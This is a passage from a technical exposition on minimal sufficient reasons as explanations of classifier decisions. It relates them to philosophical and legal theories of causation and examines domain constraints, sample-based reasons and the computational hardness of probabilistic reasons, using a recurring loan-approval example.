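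The notation of Liu and Lorini shows exactly where the argument goes wrong. They write $\langle X \rangle \varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true of at least one input that agrees with the instance on the features in $X$. Let $\mathsf{t}(c)$ mean that the class is $c$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all features. For a feature $i$ in a sufficient set $X$, compare

$$\langle X \setminus \{i\} \rangle \neg \mathsf{t}(c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \langle \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\} \rangle \neg \mathsf{t}(c).$$

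The left formula means that we can't drop $i$ from $X$, and the right one means that the output has single-change dependence on $i$. The right formula implies the left one, but not the other way round, because only $i$ may vary in the right formula, while everything outside $X$ may vary along with $i$ in the left one.

Features with single-change dependence are the necessary ones, which belong to every minimal reason. If every feature in a minimal reason is necessary, any other reason would contain all of them and so would not be minimal. Premise 3 is therefore true of a decision's minimal reasons, in the natural sense of "depends", only when there is just one. This is also the only case in which Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because".

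Even then, several changes can cancel out. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that outputs yes if $Z$ is true and $X$ and $Y$ have the same value. If all three are true, the only minimal reason is {X,Y,Z}, and changing any one of them changes the output. But if $X$ and $Y$ both become false, the output is yes again, for a different reason.

### What minimality does prove

Minimality does guarantee a weaker kind of dependence. For every feature $i$ in a minimal reason $X$, some contrastive explanation contains $i$ but no other feature in $X$.

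This holds because $X \setminus \{i\}$ is not sufficient, so some input agrees with the instance on $X \setminus \{i\}$ but has a different class. Let $D$ be the set of features in which that input differs from the instance. Changing the features in $D$ can change the output, so $D$ includes a contrastive explanation $Y$. Every contrastive explanation shares a feature with every minimal reason, and the only member of $X$ that can be in $D$ is $i$. So $Y$ contains $i$ and no other member of $X$.

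Let $\mathbf{x}'$ be an input that has a different class and differs from the instance only in features of $Y$. We can turn the instance into $\mathbf{x}'$ in two steps. The first step gives every feature in $Y$ except $i$ its value in $\mathbf{x}'$. These features are all outside $X$, and $X$ is sufficient, so the class stays the same. The second step changes $i$, which gives $\mathbf{x}'$, so the class changes.

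The output therefore has *dependence under a contingency* on every member of a minimal reason, meaning that changing that member would change the output once certain other features had changed. For employment in {E,S}, the contingency is low savings. If our applicant's savings were low, the lender would still approve her, but it would reject her if she then lost her job. For savings in {S,V}, the contingency is unemployment. The tax rate has no such contingency because the classifier does not use it.

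So premise 3 is true if "depends" means dependence under a contingency, and the argument then works. This sense of dependence is enough to exclude the tax rate, the hex and the birth-control pills, but it doesn't justify telling an applicant that she would lose the loan if she lost her job.

### Inputs that are each enough

The two kinds of dependence differ most when each of two inputs is enough by itself. The lender that approves anyone with a high salary or high savings will approve an applicant who has both. Her minimal reasons are {S} and {V}. Neither contains a redundant feature, but the decision does not have single-change dependence on either salary or savings. If we tell her that she got the loan because of her high salary, we name a feature that made no difference, since she would also have got it with a low salary and the same savings.

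Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0, and remark that we tend to call the cause "diffuse" in such a case. Any six voters form a minimal reason for the victory, but none of them could have changed the result alone.

Keeping only features with single-change dependence would leave the election victory with no explanation and give the original lender's applicant {S}, which doesn't guarantee her approval. When a decision is overdetermined, no sufficient set can consist only of features with single-change dependence.

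A contrastive explanation can show the overdetermination directly. Darwiche and Ji call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons" because each corresponds to a condition that follows from the complete reason. For the original applicant, "employed or high savings" is necessary, although neither employment nor high savings is necessary on its own.

### INUS conditions, the NESS test and actual causes

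Philosophers and lawyers dealt with overdetermination long before anyone explained classifiers. If two people each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, the house would have burned down even if only one of them had done so, but we don't want to acquit both.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Employment is an INUS condition for approval. It isn't sufficient by itself, but {E,S} is sufficient and wouldn't be without it. {E,S} is also unnecessary, since the lender approves some people who lack at least one of the two features. A minimal reason is Mackie's sufficient condition with the redundant parts removed.

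The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar idea for tort law, the *NESS test*. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes this as subordinating necessity to sufficiency, and notes that when either of two actions would have been enough for a harm, the test counts both as causes, so both fire-starters are liable.

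Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that the test is related to Mackie's proposal but objects that it leaves "sufficient" undefined. He defines the term in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), and with that definition the test agrees with his and Judea Pearl's theory on all the examples in their original paper. For classifiers, sufficiency is already defined over the whole feature space. Under that definition, the NESS causes of a decision are exactly its relevant features, since Huang and colleagues test relevance in the same way. So employment, salary and savings pass the test, and the tax rate fails.

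Halpern and Pearl's theory uses *structural equations*, which specify how the value of each variable depends on the others. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is a contingency under which changing the event changes the outcome. The contingency by itself must leave the outcome as it was, even if we reset some of the variables between cause and outcome to their actual values.
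- No smaller part of the event meets the previous condition.

The last condition requires a cause to be minimal. If Suzy throws a rock and sneezes, and the rock shatters a bottle, this condition rules out "Suzy threw and sneezed" as the cause because the sneeze, like the tax rate, is unnecessary.

A classifier has no variables between its features and its output, so the resetting clause has no effect. Every member of every minimal reason is therefore a cause, by the proof above. However, some causes are in no minimal reason. Suppose a lender approves couples if both partners have jobs, or if neither has a job and they have high savings. When a couple has two jobs and high savings, the only minimal reason for approval is the two jobs. But if both partners lost their jobs, the lender would approve them with high savings and reject them with low savings, so their savings count as a cause. This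 seems wrong, because the lender would reject them if just one of them lost a job, whatever their savings. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl also required the outcome to stay the same under every part of the contingency, as well as the whole. With this requirement, the causes of a decision based on yes-or-no features are exactly the relevant features.

Halpern later modified the theory again, and he and Chockler use the modified version in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024). This version lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. In a classifier the other features stay as they are anyway, so the causes are the contrastive explanations. For the lender's applicant the causes are {S} and {E,V}, so employment is part of a cause but not a cause by itself.

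*AUDITA* (2026), a paper on harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents, proves a matching result for monotone models. In these models, the minimal causes are the minimal hitting sets of the prime implicants that are true in the case, and a variable belongs to at least one minimal cause exactly when it is a NESS cause. The lender's rule isn't monotone, but the hitting-set duality doesn't require monotonicity, so the same correspondence holds for any classifier whose features don't affect one another.

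*Explaining Image Classifiers* also defines a "sufficient cause", which must guarantee the outcome and have at least one conjunct that is part of an actual cause. Minimal reasons more than meet this definition, because every member is part of an actual cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

These theories classify salary and employment alike as causes or parts of causes, although losing the salary alone would cost the applicant the loan and losing the job alone would not. Chockler and Halpern capture the difference with a *degree of responsibility*,

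$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the feature. If the feature isn't a cause, its responsibility is 0.

| Feature | Changes needed first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| S | none | 1 |
| E | low savings | 1/2 |
| V | unemployed | 1/2 |
| T | no contingency works | 0 |

In the 11–0 election, five other voters must change sides before any one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1.

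Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on the size of the smallest contrastive explanation containing a feature, whereas the responsibility index of Biradar and colleagues, described earlier, is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal reason containing it. Every minimal reason in both elections has six voters, so the index gives each of them 1/6 in both the landslide and the one-vote win. For the lender that approves anyone with a high salary or high savings, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each feature 1/2 because the other could replace it, while the index gives each feature 1 because it is enough on its own.

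### A feature the program never reads

Suppose the original lender runs a program that first checks whether the applicant is employed. If she is, it reads her salary and decides. Otherwise, it reads her savings. For our applicant, the program reads E and S and then stops. Yet {S,V} is a minimal reason for the approval. How can her savings be part of that reason if the program never read them?

Minimal reasons depend only on the function that the program computes, not on the steps it takes. Another program could compute the same function by reading salary first and savings next. If both are high, it can approve the applicant without reading her employment, since she qualifies with or without a job. Someone who knows only which applicants the lender approves can't tell which program it uses.

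However, the function does restrict what a correct program can do. The features that a program reads before deciding form a sufficient set, because any input with the same values for those features would lead the program through the same steps to the same output. Every sufficient set contains a minimal reason, so every correct program must read our applicant's salary, and either her employment or her savings. Conversely, for any minimal reason, we can write a correct program that reads only those features for this applicant. It approves if their values all match hers, and otherwise runs the lender's usual program. The minimal reasons are therefore the minimal sets of features that a correct program could read before deciding.

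The minimality criterion concerns which features are enough to fix the output, not which ones the program used, so the unread feature doesn't refute it. The function is what matters if the applicant wants to know who else would get approval, but {S,V} could mislead her if she wants to know whether the bank consulted her savings records.

Causal theories can represent the program's steps with extra variables. Chockler and Halpern observe that the equations in a causal model are usually obvious but the choice of variables may not be. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, the bottle shatters if either person throws, so both throws are causes. But if we add variables for whether each rock hits, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. The shattering would depend on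 his throw only if Suzy hadn't thrown, and then only because his rock would have hit. His rock didn't actually hit, and if we reset that variable to its actual value, the bottle stays whole, which violates the resetting clause.

We can do the same for the lender by adding a variable for approval through salary, $A_1 = E \wedge S$, and one for approval through savings, $A_2 = \neg E \wedge V$. For our applicant, $A_1$ is true and $A_2$ is false. To make the decision depend on her savings, we have to suppose she is unemployed, in which case the approval goes through $A_2$. Resetting $A_2$ to false removes the approval, so her savings are not a cause.

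| Test | E | S | V | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-change dependence | no | yes | no | no |
| Member of a minimal reason (NESS cause) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cause in a model with features only | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cause in a model with $A_1$ and $A_2$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read by the employment-first program | yes | yes | no | no |

The added variables can also change the degrees of responsibility. Suzy's rises from 1/2 to 1, because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and then remove her throw. Likewise, if we hold $A_2$ at false and take away the applicant's job, the lender rejects her, so employment's responsibility also becomes 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that such a setting may be unreasonable, since Billy's aim is supposed to be perfect. If we exclude it, Suzy's responsibility returns to 1/2. The lender's setting is just as odd, because it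 has an unemployed applicant with high savings who isn't approved through the savings route.

Liu and Lorini say that many disputes about causation don't arise for classifiers, because a classifier has only inputs and an output, with nothing in between. They're right about the function, but the lender runs a program to compute it, and a program can have intermediate variables. Liu and Lorini note that neural networks do have them.

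One can explain the computation inside a neural network by treating its internal components as the features. Researchers look for a small set of components, known as a *circuit*, that preserves some behaviour of the network when they disable or replace the others. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. The heads help the model to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When the researchers disabled the main heads, backup heads partly compensated, so removing a single head could have little effect. Wang and colleagues therefore tested minimality with a version of dependence under a contingency, in which a head belongs in the circuit if removing it makes a large difference after some other heads have been removed.

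A process can also use a feature that has no effect on the function's output. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a company that hires a candidate only if neither of two people rejects the application. One rejects all religious candidates and the other rejects all non-religious ones. Every candidate is rejected, so the outcome doesn't depend on religion, even under a contingency. Yet each rejection is clearly discriminatory. Beckers's definition counts the candidate's religion as a cause of the rejection because it traces the path through the person who objected. This is a more serious problem for minimal reasons than the unread savings, because an auditor who relied on them would miss the discrimination.

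### Features that affect one another

Beckers also has the result that comes closest to establishing premise 3. On his definition, having value $x$ rather than $x'$ is a cause if it is part of a minimal sufficient explanation in which $x'$ could not replace $x$. If we replace "employed" with "unemployed" in {E,S}, we get an unemployed applicant with a high salary, and that combination doesn't guarantee approval. So being employed rather than unemployed is a cause of our applicant's approval, even though she would have been approved without a job.

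Beckers proves that if the features don't affect one another, every part of a minimal sufficient explanation is a cause in this sense. If the explanation stayed sufficient whichever value a feature took, the remaining features would be sufficient without it, and the explanation would not be minimal.

The agreement isn't independent evidence for premise 3, since Beckers defines causes as parts of minimal sufficient explanations. But the definition has a practical use. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. An applicant earning 250,000 will get the loan whatever happens to her savings. She has 125,000 in savings, so she would still get the loan if her salary were cut to 200,000, but she could no longer spend all her savings and be sure of approval. Her income therefore affects whether she is guaranteed approval whatever her savings, even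 though it makes no difference to the decision. Every feature in a minimal reason makes a difference to the guarantee in this way.

The theorem requires that the features don't affect one another, which, as Beckers says, is rarely the case. In the same example, savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 doesn't get the loan. If her income were 90,000 and her savings stayed at 25,000, the total would be 215,000 and she still wouldn't get it. But if the higher income raised her savings to 29,500, the total would be 237,500 and she would. Even single-change dependence is ambiguous in such cases, because "everything else stays the same" could mean that her savings don't change or that she still saves 30% of her income.

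Sufficiency also becomes ambiguous. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000, which is enough for the loan. Beckers calls this *weak sufficiency*, which assumes that nothing interferes with the savings. If the applicant hears that her income and deposit are enough and spends 20,000 of her savings, she won't get the loan. Minimal sufficient reasons use what Beckers calls *direct sufficiency*, which must hold whatever values the other variables take, so they don't count her income and deposit alone as enough.

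When one variable affects another, something can be part of a minimal explanation without being a cause. In Beckers's example, a fire sets off the sprinklers, which save the building. Provided the sprinklers work, the fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down. Beckers doesn't count the fire as a cause, because having no fire would have been a better guarantee that didn't depend on the sprinklers. This case doesn't affect minimal sufficient reasons as defined here. If we treat the fire and the sprinklers as two separate inputs, the only minimal reason for the building's survival is that the sprinklers were on.

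### Minimality and relevance

The philosopher Kit Fine objects that minimality is the wrong way to capture relevance. His example is a statement of the form "$p$, or $p$ and $q$" when $p$ and $q$ are both true. Together, $p$ and $q$ make "$p$ and $q$" true, and therefore the whole statement, so $q$ seems relevant to its truth. But a minimality test excludes $q$ because $p$ is enough by itself.

A lender could have such a rule, with one clause approving anyone who is employed and has a high salary, and another approving anyone with a high salary. The function is equivalent to $S$, so {S} is the only minimal reason for any approval. But if the lender's program checks the employment clause first, it reads both features and approves an employed high earner under that clause. {S} would then be the wrong answer if she asked which clause she qualified under.

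Fine's objection is convincing for statements and rules, because two rules can approve the same people on different grounds. It has less force against minimal reasons, which explain a function. "$p$, or $p$ and $q$" is true in exactly the same cases as "$p$", so they are the same function, and any difference in relevance must come from how someone wrote or programmed the rule.

Logicians have also studied explanation through proofs. Francesca Poggiolesi designed a *sequent calculus*, a system of proof rules, in which each step leads from the reasons for a statement to the statement itself. An adapted version of her calculus produces all and only the minimal sufficient reasons for a classifier's decision. One worked example is the lender's rule with different letters. The calculus breaks the rule down into four conditions, all of which an approved applicant must meet:

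$$(S \vee V) \wedge (E \vee V) \wedge (S \vee \neg E) \wedge (E \vee \neg E).$$

Our applicant meets $S \vee V$ through her salary or her savings, $E \vee V$ through her job or her savings, and $S \vee \neg E$ only through her salary. Everyone meets $E \vee \neg E$, so we can ignore it. If we choose one way of meeting each of the other three conditions and discard any combination that contains a smaller one, we get {E,S} and {S,V}.

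A system built for philosophical purposes gives the same reasons as the computer scientists' definition. This agreement doesn't answer Fine, because the adapted method includes an explicit step that discards non-minimal sets. Applied to "$p$, or $p$ and $q$", it produces both {p} and {p,q} and then discards {p,q}.

### Merging and splitting features

Which sets are minimal also depends on how we divide the input into features. Suppose the lender's form combines salary and tax rate in one feature, a payroll record with four possible values. Our applicant's record shows a high salary and the higher tax rate. Each of her minimal reasons now consists of this record and either employment or savings. Every explanation therefore includes the tax rate again, although the classifier still ignores it, because the procedure can drop only whole features. The hexed salt example has the same problem if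 "hexed salt" is a single predicate, because the procedure then cannot remove the hex separately.

Merging features can also hide overdetermination, even though the lender's decisions stay the same. If we combine the two alternatives, employment and savings, into one feature with four values, the applicant has a single minimal reason, consisting of this feature and her salary. The decision now has single-change dependence on both features, because changing the combined one to "unemployed with low savings" leads to a rejection.

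Splitting can have the opposite effect. Suppose the form replaces salary with basic pay (B) and bonus (N). Either can be large enough on its own to count as a high salary, and both of the applicant's are. She now has four minimal reasons: {E,B}, {E,N}, {B,V} and {N,V}. High salary was necessary and had responsibility 1, but neither basic pay nor bonus is necessary, and each has responsibility 1/2. The decision therefore no longer has single-change dependence on any feature.

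Splitting a feature can change which reason is smallest. Suppose the lender counts someone as employed only if she has a contract and has started work, and the form lists these separately. The reason {E,S} then has three features while {S,V} still has two, so {S,V} becomes the only smallest reason. Because of this change to the form, an explainer that reports a smallest reason would cite our applicant's savings, which the employment-first program never reads.

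Splitting features as far as possible into parts that can vary separately would partly solve the problem. It would show that the tax rate in the payroll record makes no difference. But it would also make some explanations unreadable, as when an image classifier's features are single pixels, and it wouldn't settle whether salary should count as one feature or two. Someone has to decide which features are worth distinguishing before using minimality to determine which of them to keep.

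## Which inputs the guarantee must cover

A minimal sufficient reason must hold over the whole feature space, including combinations of values that no real applicant has. In the earlier example, {S} would be sufficient if no unemployed person had a high salary. In that case, it seems wrong to lengthen the explanation because of people who don't exist. The objection is stronger for images, since almost every combination of pixel values looks like noise, and any of them can serve as a counterexample.

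One answer is to check the guarantee only on inputs that can occur, and another is to check it only on inputs that somebody has recorded. We could also keep the whole feature space and accept a reason that holds for most inputs instead of all. (Some of the neural-network methods described earlier check only inputs close to the instance.)

### Domain constraints

A *domain constraint* is a rule stating which combinations of feature values can occur. Write $C(\mathbf{x})$ if the input $\mathbf{x}$ obeys the rule. A set $X$ is then sufficient under the constraint when

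$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[C(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

Monotonicity still holds, so the deletion procedure works as before. The oracle just has to look for a *possible* input with a different class.

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as a partial function, undefined on impossible inputs. They prove that the minimal reasons for an approval are the prime implicants of $C \rightarrow f$ that are true of the applicant, where $f$ is the approval formula. Existing tools can therefore compute them without changes.

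Using $C \wedge f$ is an easy mistake to make. It would require a reason to guarantee both that the applicant is possible and that the lender approves her. Suppose everyone with a high salary pays the higher tax rate and nobody else does, so that $C$ is $S \leftrightarrow T$. The prime implicants of $C \wedge f$ that are true of our applicant then give the reasons {E,S,T} and {S,V,T}, both longer than her original reasons.

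With the correct formula, a constraint never makes the shortest reason longer and can make it much shorter. A set of features that is sufficient over the whole feature space is also sufficient over part of it, so every ordinary minimal reason contains a minimal reason under the constraint. If a classifier accepts only when all $n$ features are true, the only minimal reason for an accepted input contains all $n$ features. If the constraint is that the first feature is never true without the others, that feature alone is sufficient.

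Gorji and Rubin tested this on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, using data on 6,945 patients. The encoding splits age into seven yes-or-no features, one per age group, and the constraint says that exactly one of them is true. It treats the other categories in the same way. For one patient, the tree path has five conditions. The ordinary minimal reason has four: two about motor response and pupils, and two saying that the patient is in neither the sixth nor the seventh age group. Under the constraint, being in the first age group implies both of those age conditions, which gives a reason with three conditions. (With $C \wedge f$, the reason would have to fix all 25 features that encode categories.)

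The four-condition reason is still minimal and covers patients in five age groups instead of one. For yes-or-no features without constraints, a smaller set of conditions always covers more inputs, but under constraints a shorter reason can cover fewer. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either reason here, so they report both.

Most of the tree's positive decisions already had a reason with one or two conditions. Gorji and Rubin compared the shortest reasons for the 5% that didn't.

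| Conditions in the shortest reason | Ignoring the constraint | Using the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The average falls from about 4.2 conditions to 3.5, a modest gain for a small minority of cases. But these constraints only concern how inputs are encoded, and richer constraints can change an explanation far more.

In another test, a tree classifies tic-tac-toe boards by whether X has three in a row. One board has X across the top row and O in the two bottom corners. Gorji and Rubin add the rules that X moves first and the players alternate. With these rules, one minimal reason for calling the board a win includes no X at all, only that O has the bottom-right corner and that the centre, right-middle and bottom-middle squares are empty.

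The explanation is sound if the game is over. At most six squares are full, so O has at most three. Every line through O's corner contains an empty square, and any other line would need three more Os, for a total of four. So O hasn't won, and the game isn't a draw because the board isn't full, which means X has won. But someone who asked why this board counts as a win would surely prefer to hear about the top row.

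### Features that occur together

The tax rate, which the classifier never uses, causes a similar problem for the lender. If salary and tax rate always go together, only eight of the sixteen applicants are possible, and our applicant has four minimal reasons: {E,S}, {S,V}, {E,T} and {T,V}. Everyone employed who pays the higher rate is approved, because all of them have high salaries. If we add that nobody unemployed has a high salary, six applicants are possible and the minimal reasons are {S} and {T}, so the tax rate alone is a sufficient reason for the approval.

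Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be exponentially many. For example, suppose a classifier copies one of 21 features, and a constraint makes this feature true exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If all 21 are true, the copied feature is a minimal reason. Every set of ten features from the other 20 is also a minimal reason, which adds 184,756 reasons containing only features the classifier ignores.

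They remedy this by comparing the sets of possible inputs that the explanations cover. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. Suppose everyone who pays the higher tax rate has a high salary, but some high earners don't pay it. {E,T} is then a minimal reason that covers two possible applicants. {E,S} covers those two and two others, so the rule discards {E,T}. In the example with 21 features, the rule leaves only the copied feature.

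Finding a minimal reason under constraints takes more computation than finding an ordinary one, but Gorji and Rubin show that the two tasks are about equally hard if the constraint and the classifier are easy to combine into one formula. Under Cooper and Amgoud's rule the task becomes much harder, because an explanation must be checked against every other sufficient set, not just its own subsets.

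The rule also can't help when salary and tax rate always go together, because {E,S} and {E,T} then cover the same possible applicants and neither eliminates the other. A second lender whose formula uses the tax rate where the first lender's uses salary would make the same decision about every possible applicant. Gorji and Rubin require that reasons under a constraint not depend on what the classifier does with impossible inputs. This seems reasonable, but any definition that meets the requirement has to give both lenders the same reasons. If it leaves out the tax rate because the first lender ignores it, it also leaves out the tax rate for the second lender, who uses it.

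Gorji and Rubin suggest that we may treat {E,S} and {E,T} as two ways of stating the same reason. This avoids counting the reason twice, but someone still has to choose which way to state it.

The two lenders' decisions differ only for impossible applicants, such as an employed person with a low salary who pays the higher rate. This is a good argument for keeping impossible inputs in some cases. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a classifier uses ethnicity or a postcode that matches it perfectly in the data. To find out, the auditor has to try combinations that the data don't contain. An applicant who only wants to know which of her circumstances are enough in practice doesn't need those combinations, and the shorter reasons will suit her better, but {T} doesn't show that the lender looked at her tax rate.

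### Learning constraints from data

Someone has to supply the constraints. Some are certain, such as that a patient belongs to only one age group, but many useful ones are not written down anywhere. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract background knowledge and use it to compute explanations. They report that using this knowledge substantially shortens minimal reasons and makes them faster to compute. Contrastive explanations get longer and may take more time to find.

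The lender's example shows why the effects differ. Without constraints, one of our applicant's contrastive explanations is {S}. If salary and tax rate always go together, she can't change one without the other, so {S} becomes {S,T}. The hitting-set duality still holds, because its proof works for any set of inputs that includes the instance. The two contrastive explanations {S,T} and {E,V} give exactly the four minimal reasons listed above. If high earners are also always employed, {E,V} disappears, since she can't lose her job and keep her salary.

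Yu and colleagues consider the longer contrastive explanations far more useful, because the shorter ones are based on the assumption that every combination of values is possible. They add that background knowledge makes checks of heuristic explanations more accurate. This matters for the audit of LIME and Anchor described earlier, which counted an explanation as incorrect even if its only counterexamples could never occur.

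A rule that held for every past applicant can still fail for the next one. Someone with a low-salary job might pay the higher tax rate because of investment income. She would match {E,T}, but the lender would reject her. The ordinary reason {E,S} avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on the rule.

### Checking only recorded cases

We can also check sufficiency against a sample, such as the training data, instead of using constraints. A set of features passes if every case in the sample that matches the instance on those features has the same class as the instance. This takes one pass through a list of inputs and decisions, with no solver and no access to the model. Marques-Silva calls such explanations *model-agnostic*.

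Suppose the lender has recorded four decisions, including our applicant's.

| Applicant | Employed | High salary | High savings | Higher tax rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | yes | yes | yes | yes | approved |
| Ann | no | no | no | no | rejected |
| Beth | yes | no | yes | no | rejected |
| Carol | no | no | yes | no | approved |

A reason for our applicant's approval must distinguish her from Ann and Beth. She differs from Ann in every feature and from Beth in salary and tax rate, so her minimal reasons relative to the sample are {S} (salary) and {T} (tax rate). Ann's rejection has only one minimal reason, her low savings, because nothing else distinguishes her from Carol.

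An employed person with a high salary, low savings and the higher tax rate matches both of our applicant's reasons for approval, but also Ann's reason for rejection. The lender would approve this person, so Ann's reason is wrong.

If reasons hold over the whole feature space, no input can match both a reason for approval and a reason for rejection, because the classifier would have to give it both classes. Cooper and Amgoud find that using a sample instead greatly reduces the worst-case complexity but loses a property that ensures a kind of global coherence among the explanations.

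Leila Amgoud and several co-authors have studied which desirable properties, or *axioms*, an explainer can satisfy together, and have found that some are incompatible. The lender's records are enough to prove that three of them conflict: explaining every recorded decision, using only reasons that are minimal relative to the sample, and never giving explanations for different classes that one input could match. An explainer with the first two properties has to say "low savings" for Ann, and can say either "high salary" or "higher tax rate" for our applicant. Either way, someone with a high salary, low savings and the higher tax rate matches both Ann's explanation and the applicant's.

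The most natural solution is to give up minimality relative to the sample. For example, an explainer could give "employed with a high salary" as the reason for our applicant and "unemployed with low savings" for Ann, since nobody can match both. More generally, we can take any complete classifier that agrees with the records and use its reasons. In 2024 Amgoud, Martin Cooper and Salim Debbaoui described a family of explainers that explain every decision and remain consistent in this way. But the records don't determine which complete classifier to use, and the one we pick may differ from the lender's.

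Marques-Silva acknowledges that sample-based explanations have drawbacks but has continued to work on them. In 2025 he, Jairo Lefebre-Lobaina and Maria Vanina Martinez published methods for computing them. The methods use satisfiability solvers to find the smallest explanations, because finding a smallest reason is hard even with a sample. A 2026 paper on explanations "by consensus", by Carlos Mencía, Raúl Mencía, Ramon Béjar and Marques-Silva, addresses the drawbacks of sample-based explanations.

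Even with faster methods, sample-based reasons depend on which cases are in the sample. Each feature in a minimal reason must rule out at least one recorded case of a different class that the other features don't, so a reason can't have more features than there are such cases. A bank with three recorded rejections would explain every approval with at most three features, even if its classifier required twenty. A sample-based reason may therefore be short only because the bank has recorded few rejections.

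### Reasons that hold with high probability

Exact reasons can be too long for people to use. The unanimous vote among 1,001 features described earlier has reasons with 501 features each. If we fix only 51 of the votes and choose the rest by tossing coins, though, the outcome stays the same about 95% of the time. *Probabilistic reasons* exploit this by requiring the class only with probability at least $d$:

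$$\Pr_{\mathbf{x}}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \;\big|\; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \geq d.$$

The probability depends on how we draw $\mathbf{x}$. With $d = 1$ and a distribution that excludes only the impossible inputs, the guarantee is sufficiency under a domain constraint. With $d = 1$ and a random draw from the recorded cases, it is sufficiency relative to the sample. Most of the theory instead takes $d$ below 1 and makes every input equally likely. Under that uniform distribution, applicants who match ours are approved with the following probabilities, which stay the same if we also fix the tax rate.

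| Fixed features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| {E} | 1/2 |
| {S} | 3/4 |
| {V} | 3/4 |
| {E,V} | 1/2 |
| {E,S} or {S,V} | 1 |

With $d = 0.7$, the applicant's minimal probabilistic reasons are {S} and {V}. As we saw when defining minimal reasons, monotonicity fails here, since {V} passes but {E,V} doesn't. Anyone who knows that she is employed and has high savings should expect approval with probability 1/2, not 3/4. Salmon's theory of explanation would also reject {V}, because applicants with high savings don't form a homogeneous class. The lender approves half of those with jobs and all of those without.

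Without monotonicity, the deletion procedure can stop too early. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ can each be 1, 2 or 3, and the class is positive when both equal 1 or neither does. The instance is (1,1) and $d = 0.5$. With both features fixed, the class is positive with probability 1, so {a,b} passes. If we free $b$, only one of its three values keeps the class positive, so the probability is 1/3 and {a} fails. By symmetry, {b} also fails, and the procedure keeps both features. But the empty set passes with a probability of 5/9, because the class is positive for (1,1) and for the four inputs in which neither feature equals 1.

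So {a,b} isn't minimal, even though we can't remove either feature alone. Researchers call such a set *locally minimal*. For a probabilistic reason, checking one feature at a time proves only local minimality.

### How hard probabilistic reasons are to find

One counterexample is enough to refute an exact reason, but checking a probabilistic reason requires counting the counterexamples. In 2021 Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, for classifiers written as Boolean circuits, deciding whether a probabilistic reason of limited size exists is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete for any threshold $d$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. For problems in this class, a "yes" answer has a short proof, but checking the proof may require an oracle that can tell whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. Finding a small probabilistic reason is at least as hard as finding a smallest exact reason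 for a neural network. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) conclude that this problem is almost certainly beyond the reach of today's solvers.

Counting is easy for a decision tree, because we can add up the shares of matching inputs that reach each leaf. But *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal probabilistic reason for every tree and every $d$. This is hard because freeing several features together can help even when freeing any one of them alone hurts, as with $a$ and $b$. The proof shows that finding a group of features we can free without lowering the probability is as hard as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another.

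The same paper identifies two exceptions: trees in which each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, and monotone classifiers for which counting is easy. If a monotone classifier accepts an instance, freeing a false feature can't lower the probability of acceptance, so we can free all the false features first. The remaining fixed features are all true, and freeing them can't raise the probability, so freeing one feature at a time works again.

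One might hope to find a reason that is at least close to the smallest. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that this is also out of reach in general. For any small $\varepsilon$ and a tree with $n$ features, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell these two cases apart:

- some set of at most $n^{\varepsilon}$ features gives the class with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$;
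- no set of fewer than $n - n^{\varepsilon}$ features gives it even with probability $\varepsilon$.

With 10,000 features and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the two cases would be that either some set of ten features works 75% of the time, or no set of fewer than 9,990 features works even 25% of the time. The theorem assumes that satisfiability can't be solved in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. This assumption is a little stronger than P ≠ NP. Wäldchen and colleagues had already proved a similar result for circuits.

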